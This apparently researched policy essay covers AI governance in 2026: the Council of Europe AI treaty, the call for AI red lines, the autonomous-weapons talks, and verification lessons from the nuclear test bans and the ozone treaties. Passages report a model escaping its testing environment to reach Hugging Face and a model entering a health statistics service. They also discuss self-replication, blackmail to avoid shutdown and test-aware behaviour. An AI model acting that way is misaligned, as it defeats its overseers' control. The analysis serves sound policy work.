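For frontier models, the exemption for research matters most. The treaty does not cover systems that are not yet available for use, unless someone tests them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Some of the worst accidents could happen at this stage. An OpenAI model entered an Australian health statistics service in June 2026 during an internal exercise. The parties would have to decide whether the exemption covers such an exercise, and the treaty's text provides little guidance. The companies' promises in Seoul, though not binding, clearly covered development as well as release.

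### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The treaty was not in force in early December 2026. It has 21 signatories: the EU, 15 of the Council's member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified it. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

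Four more signatories must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, and at least three of them must be member states of the Council of Europe. No EU country has signed separately, so the obvious candidates are Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and smaller states such as Iceland and Moldova. Switzerland was still discussing its path to ratification in September. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so even if all four ratified before the end of December, it would take effect no earlier than April 2027.

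The delay also keeps other countries from joining. Only the Council's members, the EU and the countries that helped to write the text can sign now. Others, such as India or Brazil, can join only once the treaty is in force, and then only if every existing party agrees to invite them.

### Who would check compliance?

Once the treaty is in force, a Conference of the Parties will discuss how well it works and whether to add to it. Each party must report to the conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that. With a start in April 2027, the EU could submit its first report as late as spring 2029.

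The conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine anyone or send inspectors. The independent bodies that parties must set up at home could do more, because they are supposed to have real powers. How much they find out will depend on the budgets and laws each government gives them. A party can leave with little more than three months' notice, slightly less than Finke recommends for a treaty on frontier AI.

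According to the preamble, the parties may supplement the convention with "further instruments" on specific issues. Framework conventions are meant to be extended this way, and a protocol on testing frontier models would be consistent with the text. But the conference that would normally consider such a protocol cannot meet until the treaty takes effect.

### What the compromises bought

The flexible clause on companies probably made it much easier for the United States to sign in September 2024, because the country had no general federal law on AI and did not have to promise one. The exemptions for security and defence removed another reason not to sign. A treaty that bound every company to the same rules would have been stricter, but it might have attracted only European states with similar laws.

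Governments accepted weaker commitments in the treaty and have so far gained little in return, as it has not yet changed behaviour. Twenty of the 21 signatories have not ratified it, so their only duty under it is a general one not to defeat its purpose before they decide whether to ratify. The United States has changed president since signing, and its ratification now looks very unlikely. The one signatory that has ratified will implement the treaty's rules for companies through a law it passed before the treaty opened for signature.

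The treaty could have more effect if states with weaker laws ratify it. For a country such as Moldova or Uruguay, an independent supervisor and a right to contest AI decisions could be a substantial change. The treaty might also make these protections harder to repeal. These gains would go to people subject to AI decisions, but the treaty offers almost nothing to a government worried about self-copying models or biological weapons.

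### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, who later became co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced a more demanding goal in a speech at the opening of the General Assembly's high-level week. More than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, had signed a call for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. They wanted the lines to be clear and verifiable, with strong enforcement and an independent organisation to put them into practice.

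The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and the writers Stephen Fry and Yuval Noah Harari. Three nonprofit research groups organised the call: the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California.

They suggested two kinds of red lines as examples. Some concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, social scoring, lethal autonomous weapons and nuclear warfare. Others concern what an AI system does even if nobody wants it to, such as copying itself without permission.

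The organisers did not propose a final list, because they wanted governments to decide where the lines should be. This probably also helped attract signatures. Someone who fears a loss of control over AI and someone who fears police surveillance can both support the principle of red lines, but might not sign each other's list. The disadvantage is that the call left governments to do the hardest part of the work in about fifteen months.

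### Could two of these lines work?

Governments could agree to ban AI impersonation, so that no company may let people believe they are talking to a human when they are talking to AI. A phone agent that introduces itself as "Anna from your bank" would clearly break this rule. A character in a computer game would not, and neither would a synthetic voice for a patient who can no longer speak. Lawyers have drafted harder definitions than this one, though they would need to write some exceptions.

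Compliance would also be fairly easy to check. A regulator or journalist could call the bank and ask Anna whether she is a person, much as researchers posted AI images on social networks to see whether the platforms labelled them. Criminals who run their own copy of a model would ignore the rule, as they already ignore laws against fraud, and the police would have to catch them in the usual ways. The Council of Europe treaty contains a milder version of this rule, which governments could build on.

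A workable definition of **self-replication** might be that a model copies its weights to a computer outside its operator's control and runs there, without a human having told it to. The last condition excludes ordinary copying, since developers routinely copy models between servers and AI agents routinely start copies of themselves with permission. But it needs careful wording, because if a user tells an agent to finish a job whatever it takes, and the agent rents a server and copies itself there, lawyers could dispute whether a human had told it to.

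Deciding whether to forbid the act or the ability is harder. A ban on the act could come too late, because the first breach might be the disaster governments wanted to prevent, and the developer might be the only one to know of it. A ban on releasing models with the ability could work earlier. Evaluators could give a model the separate steps in a sealed environment, such as obtaining a server, copying the files and starting the program, and record how many it completes. But they would need the developer's cooperation, an agreed pass mark and some confidence that the model was not behaving differently because it had recognised the test, and governments cannot reliably count on any of these at present.

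The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, suggested a related line in September 2026, saying that AI is too powerful if it "escapes its testing environment" or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, notes that OpenAI had confirmed in July that one of its models broke out of such an environment and reached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On a literal reading, a company had crossed Türk's line two months before he proposed it. Governments that adopted the line would also have to agree on how to respond when it is crossed. They could require the developer to fix the environment, withdraw the model or stop training its successor, and these would have very different consequences.

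### How far governments had come by December 2026

With less than four weeks left before the deadline, governments had not agreed on a global list of red lines. Some narrower lines exist. The EU's AI Act bans social scoring and, since 2 December, nudifier systems, and the United States and China affirmed in Lima that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these came from the call. The Lima statement predates it, and EU legislators banned nudifiers in response to a scandal.

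Companies have also set their own red lines, but customers can press them to drop these limits. In early 2026 the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to remove contract terms that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Employees at Google and OpenAI responded by calling for similar limits, and Senator Adam Schiff proposed a bill to put Anthropic's terms into law. A law would be more secure than a contract, but it would bind only one country.

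Within days of the call for red lines, in September 2025, White House science director Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump told the General Assembly much the same a year later.

### Guterres's framework and the Bridgetown summit

At the General Assembly's debate on 22 September 2026, Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. In the same debate, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He wanted to encourage the technology rather than restrain it, but promised to watch it closely.

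Three days later he and Xi announced their incident channel. The two positions are compatible because a channel between two governments gives nobody else a say over American companies, while independent oversight might. This suggests that the United States objects mainly to who would be in charge, and that a framework without a central overseer would have a better chance of winning its support.

Other leaders wanted more oversight, but for different reasons. Macron argued that countries should be able to do their own audits of AI models so that they would not depend on a few private companies. Brazil's President Lula accused a handful of technology firms of bypassing the UN and its scientific panel.

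Guterres added a deadline on 23 November, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he asked governments to develop the framework within a year. He also asked for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

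The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. As in Geneva in July, many developing countries wanted access at least as much as safety.

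The next day Guterres described the framework more fully to the Security Council, saying that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and the safeguards those risks require, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he asked for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but he did not ask for the wider framework to be binding, so it could turn out to be another voluntary document.

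A year is little time. Governments decided in September 2024 to create the UN's scientific panel, then took eleven months to settle its terms and six more to appoint its members, even though the panel has no power over anyone. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so he will not be there to press them. A majority in the General Assembly could adopt a framework over American objections, but the Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, and an overseer could not enter American laboratories without American help.

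### Autonomous weapons: more than ten years of talks

Negotiators on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have been trying to reach an agreement for much longer. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 framework convention with 128 parties and five protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

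In September 2026 their expert group agreed on a set of elements for a future instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), who writes for a newsletter that favours a treaty (*Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). By the middle of the Review Conference in November, campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

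The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank over the last two days:

1. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the main wording in square brackets, which mark text that is still in dispute. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
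2. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what that meant.
3. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer said that the instrument would be binding.
4. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

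The experts therefore have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write an instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

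Both reactions are understandable, because the group has to produce a text by a set date for the first time, but the two most reluctant powers can block that text as easily as they blocked the word "negotiate". The Council of Europe avoided this problem by negotiating without Russia and China and by leaving out defence. That made agreement possible, but the treaty does not cover one of the main producers of AI or the uses that rivals fear most.

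### Are binding rules premature?

Opponents of binding rules make a serious argument that mistakes in a treaty are hard to fix. An AI treaty written in 2022 would have predated ChatGPT, and every party to the Council of Europe convention has to accept an amendment before it takes effect. A treaty with the wrong threshold could therefore stay wrong for years. The Council's drafters dealt with this by keeping the duties general, which also made them weak. Where a rule depends on something nobody can yet measure reliably, such as self-replication, it is reasonable to settle how to measure it first.

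The same argument is much less convincing for uses that anyone can recognise. Governments do not need better science to require a bank to disclose that its phone agent is a machine. They have also banned a weapon before armies used it widely, when the parties to the weapons convention adopted a protocol against blinding lasers in 1995. That ban was easier to agree because few generals thought they needed such lasers, whereas many now want autonomous weapons.

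Advocates of immediate binding rules make the opposite complaint, that weak steps use up time needed for stronger ones. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the Geneva result would "drag out discussions for years with no meaningful solution in sight". Armies are already using AI to choose targets. A two-year mandate lets reluctant governments say work is under way and gives their more willing partners a reason to wait.

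But the record does not show that voluntary steps generally delay binding ones. The Seoul commitments contributed to California's law, which followed within sixteen months. In Geneva, the obstacle was that Russia and the United States opposed a treaty, and they would have done so even if the earlier talks had never taken place. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, described a more basic difficulty at a meeting in New York in September. He said that rules must assure states "that restraint will not undermine their legitimate security interests" (Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026)). A government that cannot tell whether its rival has given up a weapon has a reason to keep its own, whether the promise is voluntary or binding.

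If supporters stay in a forum where their opponents have a veto, they are choosing the delay. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines gave up on the same weapons convention and signed a separate treaty in Ottawa in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not, and in 2025 five NATO members that border Russia decided to leave. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be agreed just as quickly but would have the same weakness. It would still be worth having for the states that signed it, but would do little to restrain the armies furthest ahead.

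## Earlier agreements that grew: nuclear testing and the ozone layer

Rival governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons even though each feared that the other would cheat. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned only the nuclear tests they could detect from a distance, and later agreements covered more tests as detection improved. Similarly, the first ozone treaty, in 1985, required no cuts in the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, but governments later phased out nearly all of them.

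### The hotline and the partial test ban, 1963

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline, and it was working ten weeks later. Neither side had to give up a weapon, admit an inspector or even send a message. They did not take on a duty to report until September 1971, when they promised to notify each other at once of any nuclear accident that might cause a detonation. On the same day they agreed to upgrade the hotline.

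The two superpowers had a hotline for eight years before they agreed on what they had to report over it. The American and Chinese governments have likewise announced their channel for AI incidents before defining what counts as an incident.

A test ban was much harder, because a government that kept its promise could fall behind one that cheated. The Soviet Union included a test ban in its May 1955 proposals, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, but negotiators kept returning to inspections. An open-air explosion releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of kilometres away. An underground explosion mainly sends out seismic waves, which experts at the time often could not distinguish from those of a small earthquake. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections, an American participant explained that inspectors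 would have had to follow up a suspicious "wiggle on the seismograph".

Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would spy. In June 1957 they accepted inspections in principle but refused to say how many they would allow, according to Time. In December 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three a year, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. The United States lowered its demand to seven that winter, and the talks broke down over the remaining difference of four or five inspections.

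Western negotiators had already offered a choice between a complete ban with inspections and a ban without inspections that left out underground tests. In May 1963, 34 US senators proposed a resolution supporting a partial ban. Negotiators from the three powers met on 15 July and finished the treaty in ten days, helped by the years they had spent narrowing their differences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty* confirms that underground tests were left out partly because of doubts about detecting them. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

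The treaty reduced radioactive fallout, but the superpowers moved their tests underground and continued to develop weapons. According to the Nuclear Museum, the US State Department concedes that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development but considers it an important precedent. The museum also cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who argues that the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests more expensive. France and China did not join and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

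Even underground tests, which the treaty permitted, caused disputes, because it forbids those that send radioactive debris across a border. In December 1970 the American Baneberry test blew a cloud of radioactive dust 8,000 feet high. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that American officials noted Soviet "technical violations", while a "gentlemen's agreement" spared both governments public criticism. The agreement was probably sensible, since a leak gave neither side a better weapon and a public quarrel could have endangered the treaty. But it also meant the public could not take official silence as proof of compliance.

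### From a limit of 150 kilotons to a complete ban

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose preamble cites the partial test ban's promise to seek an end to all tests, forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. IAEA inspectors check that these states do not divert nuclear material from civilian plants. The five recognised nuclear powers accepted no such inspection of their weapons and promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stricter model agreement, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

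In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet*, 2017). With the instruments available, a threshold was easier to verify than a complete ban because seismologists could detect large explosions more easily than small ones. Neither country ratified the treaty for many years, but both announced in 1976 that they would respect the limit, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

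American officials nevertheless suspected Soviet violations, partly because of geology. The hard rock at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmitted seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an analyst who judged a Soviet test by the Nevada scale would overestimate its yield and could mistake a legal test for a violation.

The two governments began new talks on verification in November 1987. The following year, each measured an explosion at the other's test site. In one method, technicians lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread, and scientists calculated the size of the explosion from the wave's speed. They could then compare this result with the seismic record and correct their scale for estimating size from seismic data.

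The governments agreed on new verification terms in June 1990, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after they had signed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with making ratification possible. The experiments helped, but they also depended on Mikhail Gorbachev's government being willing to let Americans into a secret test site.

Talks on a complete ban began in January 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, according to the Nuclear Museum. Seismologists had been preparing for it since 1976, when an international expert group in Geneva began planning a worldwide exchange of seismic data, which it later tested. Their work gave the treaty's designers a monitoring system to build on. In 1995, the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had also promised to finish negotiating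 the ban by 1996. The complete ban therefore built on earlier institutions as well as continuing earlier aims.

| Agreement | In force | What it restricts | How others can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | October 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Air samples, sound sensors and satellites | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | March 1970 | Acquisition of nuclear weapons by more states | IAEA inspections of civilian nuclear material | The weapons of five nuclear powers |
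| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | December 1990 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | Seismology, later with measurements on site | Smaller underground tests |
| Comprehensive ban, 1996 | Not in force | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors; inspections once in force | Weapons design without explosions |

The limits of verification largely explain what each agreement up to 1990 covered, but they explain much less about why the complete ban is still not in force. Its monitoring network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the explosion was smaller than one kiloton. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, some opponents there worried about even smaller secret tests, but they also wanted to keep the option of testing American weapons.

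The treaty's own rules made the delay worse. The partial ban needed only three ratifications, but this treaty can take effect only after 44 named states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. Eight of these states, including the United States, China and India, have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

Still, most nuclear powers stopped testing. From 1999 to 2024, North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test. The treaty may have made testing more embarrassing, but it did not start the pause, because Russia and the United States had suspended their tests before negotiations began.

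### How the ozone treaties grew stricter

CFCs are chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments agreed to study the damage to the ozone layer and exchange information. British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole over Antarctica two months later. A United Nations handbook lists the hole among the discoveries that prompted action, but it can have influenced only the next step, the Montreal Protocol of September 1987.

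The original *Montreal Protocol* required industrial countries to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then cut it in stages to half the 1986 level. It let producers exceed their limits by up to 15% of 1986 production, partly to supply developing countries. Those countries also had ten extra years to comply.

The negotiators included a rule for tightening these cuts without a new treaty. As set out in the *Montreal Protocol* and its later amendments, the procedure works like this:

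1. Expert panels review the science, the available technology and the costs at least every four years.
2. The secretariat circulates any proposal for a stricter limit or an earlier deadline at least six months before the parties meet.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide.
4. The decision binds every party, usually six months after official notice of it, even if the party voted against it and without any fresh ratification.

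At first, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the largest users great influence. A 1990 amendment, reproduced by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), instead required separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. Each group could then block a change it found unfair.

The rule saved a good deal of time. On 29 June 1990 in London, the parties replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. This decision took effect about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). At the same meeting, the parties added new chemicals to the protocol. That change required an amendment and ordinary ratification, so it did not take effect until August 1992, about 25 months after the meeting.

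In November 1992 the parties brought the deadline for phasing out CFCs in industrial countries forward to 1996. They also used the same rule to make small changes. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* tightened the cap on HCFCs, an early substitute for CFCs, by replacing "three point one" with "two point eight".

The rule covers only chemicals already on the protocol's lists. By 2016, many companies had switched to HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. The parties agreed in Kigali to reduce HFCs too, but this required another amendment, which binds only states that ratify it. Governments had consented in advance to stricter limits on a known problem, but they still wanted to decide separately whether to take on a new one.

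#### Trade, money and substitutes

The protocol required its parties to ban imports of CFCs from non-members and restrict exports to them, so a country that stayed outside risked losing both supplies and customers. These trade rules also protected companies in member countries from rivals that might have moved production abroad to escape the limits.

China and India had refused to sign in 1987, and both wanted help with the cost of new technology. In 1990 the parties agreed that industrial countries would pay into a new fund to cover the extra costs of compliance in poorer ones. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade rules had already given countries a financial reason to join, and the fund helped poorer ones afford it.

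Both measures would have been much weaker without substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it could sell substitutes to many of the same customers. Once a company had invested in substitutes, cheap CFCs from a competitor threatened its business, so it had a reason to support a wider ban.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, cite research which concluded that the protocol's first cuts were mostly ones that polluters were already prepared to make. That is a serious objection to giving the 1987 agreement all the credit. It is less convincing for the later phase-out in poorer countries, many of which were still increasing their use of CFCs and received money to stop.

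Governments report their own production and trade figures under the ozone rules, but scientists can also check compliance by measuring the chemicals in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen unexpectedly, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### Do small agreements lead to deep ones?

States comply with most of their international agreements even though punishment is rare. The "managerial school" of scholars concludes that governments should worry less about punishment and concentrate on clear rules, openness and technical help. Downs and colleagues think the high rate of compliance is misleading, because states mostly sign agreements that are easy to keep. They compare it to judging a school orchestra by how few mistakes it makes, when the orchestra may have chosen easier music. The SALT II arms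 agreement of 1979, for instance, would have allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50% to 70%.

Downs and colleagues use tariffs to show why deeper agreements need more enforcement. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100% agree to reduce them. Each would gain by cheating while the other complies. If one cheats, the other restores its old tariff for a fixed number of periods. The threat of two such periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Larger cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

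The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions about interest rates and how much each country values protection. The argument also assumes that each side wants to cheat and can see when the other has done so. It doesn't apply to an agreement that everyone wants to keep anyway, such as a common format for incident reports.

Enforcement is easier if negotiators choose a rule that inspectors can check. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and discharges were 3 to 30 times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. A port inspector could check a ship's certificate and detain the ship, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

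Downs and colleagues suggest that a deep agreement might begin with a small group of committed states, though in 1996 they did not claim to know whether breadth always reduces depth. They developed the idea in later work using a simple vote. For example, if eleven countries each want a different limit on pollution and set a common one by majority vote, the sixth-strictest preference wins. If only the five strictest countries join, the third-strictest wins, and the limit is tighter. Other countries can join later, once they are willing to accept that limit.

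Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, points out that this result depends on having the same limit for everyone. If countries can accept different limits, a reluctant one can make a small cut without weakening what the others do. In Gilligan's example, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

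| Country | No treaty | All five join | High polluter stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 |
| Each of three others | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 |
| High polluter | 2 | 1.34 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.182 | 3.465 |

The wider treaty also requires larger cuts. The high polluter's cut benefits everyone else, so the proposer can ask the three others to cut more and they will still accept. The Montreal Protocol is a fair real-world example. It started with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption, and its members could have different levels of pollution.

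But Gilligan assumes that there is no treaty unless every invited country accepts. The high polluter would prefer to stay out while the others cut pollution, and in practice it often can. Chacha and Nussipov offer a partial reconciliation from trade policy in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, arguing that breadth reduces depth in a group's initial agreement but not in follow-up ones.

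Both models take governments' preferences as fixed. Urpelainen (2013), in *A model of dynamic climate governance*, focuses more on changing them, arguing that when politics rules out a complete solution, governments should seek "small wins" that improve technology and build political support for a larger agreement later. Hale (2018) similarly argues that early action can make later action cheaper. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, add that partial efforts can build confidence.

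This theory assumes that an early success creates supporters who gain from going further. DuPont's change of position is a good example, but the partial test ban fits the theory badly. Fallout had driven much of the public protest against testing, so people had less reason to protest once the tests moved underground. Meanwhile, the weapons laboratories learned to work with underground tests and had strong reason to defend them. A small win can therefore satisfy the public while leaving the opponents of a stricter agreement as strong as before.

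### Kyoto: a similar start that led to much less

The climate negotiators followed the ozone model by adding the Kyoto Protocol to their framework convention. The protocol set emissions targets for industrial countries only, and these averaged about 5% below 1990 levels for the years 2008 to 2012. The targets differed from country to country, as Gilligan recommends.

The Kyoto Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But no country had to accept a target for the next period, and Japan and Russia declined.

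The industrial countries that stayed in all met their first targets, some by buying credits from abroad, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. Hovi, Skodvin and Aakre (2013) found that two decades of climate negotiations had made "very limited progress" in curbing global emissions. This closely matches the pattern Downs and colleagues had warned about, in which states keep their promises because they promised little or because the unwilling states have left.

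Kyoto lacked most of what had helped the ozone treaties. Its members did not have to restrict trade with non-members, so companies could gain by producing elsewhere. Replacements for fossil fuels were expensive at the time, and almost every business and household would have had to change how it used energy, whereas a few chemical companies could largely replace CFCs. A framework convention and a first protocol are therefore a poor predictor of success when the next step would cost members much more.

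### Which of these conditions does AI share?

AI resembles nuclear testing in that two rivals lead the field. The United States and China could begin a limited agreement between themselves, much as three governments did in 1963, without waiting for many others to ratify it. In both fields, outsiders can also see only some of the activity. Companies release AI models publicly but train them and use them internally in private. A rule that covered only released models would be relatively easy to check, but developers could keep building more dangerous systems for internal use, just as the superpowers kept testing underground.

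AI development leaves much weaker physical evidence than nuclear testing. A nuclear explosion sends debris or seismic waves across borders. Large data centres are visible and use a great deal of power, but a training run leaves no comparable trace that identifies the model or its abilities. Governments also carried out nuclear tests themselves, whereas private companies develop most frontier models, so a government that signs an AI agreement must first be able to control its own companies. A fixed compute threshold also allows more capable models over time, as developers learn to do more with the same amount of computation, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests represented the same amount of energy in 1990 as in 1974.

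AI resembles the ozone case mainly in its economics. A few companies make the most advanced AI chips, as a few companies once made most CFCs, so trade restrictions could put pressure on countries that don't join an agreement. Many poorer countries want computing power and training, as their governments made clear in Geneva and Bridgetown, and help with these could give them a reason to join. Expert panels already review the evidence on AI, but governments have no agreed measure of danger like the one the ozone treaties use to compare chemicals.

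Unlike CFCs, AI mostly lacks a substitute. Refrigerator buyers did not care which gas did the cooling, but customers who want the most capable model will not be satisfied with a less capable one. Governments also see advanced AI as a source of military and economic power, which was never true of CFCs. The comparison is more encouraging for narrower dangers. Most customers have no use for help with making a biological weapon, so a model that reliably refuses to give it could serve them almost as well.

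## What can be verified now and what needs new tools

To check whether a rival is keeping an AI agreement, a government has to combine evidence from buildings, chips, records and people, because AI development leaves no trace as clear as the seismic waves from a nuclear test.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews to divide the job into four tasks:

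1. Find out whether anyone has hidden data centres or large, scattered collections of AI chips.
2. Account for what the chips in known data centres did.
3. Confirm that developers trained their models, and produced the models' outputs, as declared.
4. Confirm that the models have the required properties, for instance by running an agreed test of how much they help with weapons of mass destruction.

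They consider only the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which excludes most universities and small companies. They think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks: security features in chips, taps on the networks between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. A complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and satellite images would supplement the six layers. But a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

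| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres and their approximate power | Small sites, and what the chips compute | Few from images; patterns of use from electricity records | In use |
| Chip registries and inspections | Missing or relocated chips | What the chips did between visits | Stock, layout and suppliers | Inspections possible now; registries still to be set up |
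| Re-running parts of a training run | False training records | Work that nobody recorded | Code, data and models, unless a secure site does the checking | Needs years of development |
| Power sensors on chips | Training disguised as other work | The exact amount of computation | General patterns of use | Laboratory tests |
| Network taps | Data leaving a site that does not match its records | Computation whose results stay inside | Few at first; more when a verifier asks for the underlying data | Designs |
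| Features built into chips | A chip's location and the software it runs | Hidden flaws and tampering | Potentially a great deal | Partly on sale, but not secure enough |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything that staff know | Secrets that loyal staff keep | Whatever staff disclose | Possible now |

### What outsiders can see at Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, explain how the research group Epoch AI estimated its capacity without going inside:

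1. **Find the AI buildings.** The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the north have far fewer cooling towers, so they are unlikely to house powerful AI chips.
2. **Estimate the power.** The type, size and number of cooling units show how much heat a building can get rid of, and therefore roughly how much power its computers can use. The four suitable buildings came to 286 megawatts (MW).
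3. **Check for activity.** Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured traces around moving fans suggested that three of the four were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts these three at 170 MW.
4. **Estimate the chips.** Huawei's sales figures, with an assumed delay of four months between sale and use, pointed to about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
5. **Convert to a common unit.** A 910C does about 76% of the work of Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a yardstick. The total was 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

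The 90% interval around that total runs from 36,000 to 141,000. If China had declared 40,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger, the estimate could not have disproved the declaration. Images are better at showing growth. Epoch AI tracked the site building by building as it grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026.

Electricity records can help identify data centres, which draw a large, steady load day and night. But cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories do too, and a foreign government would need the local utility's cooperation to see the records.

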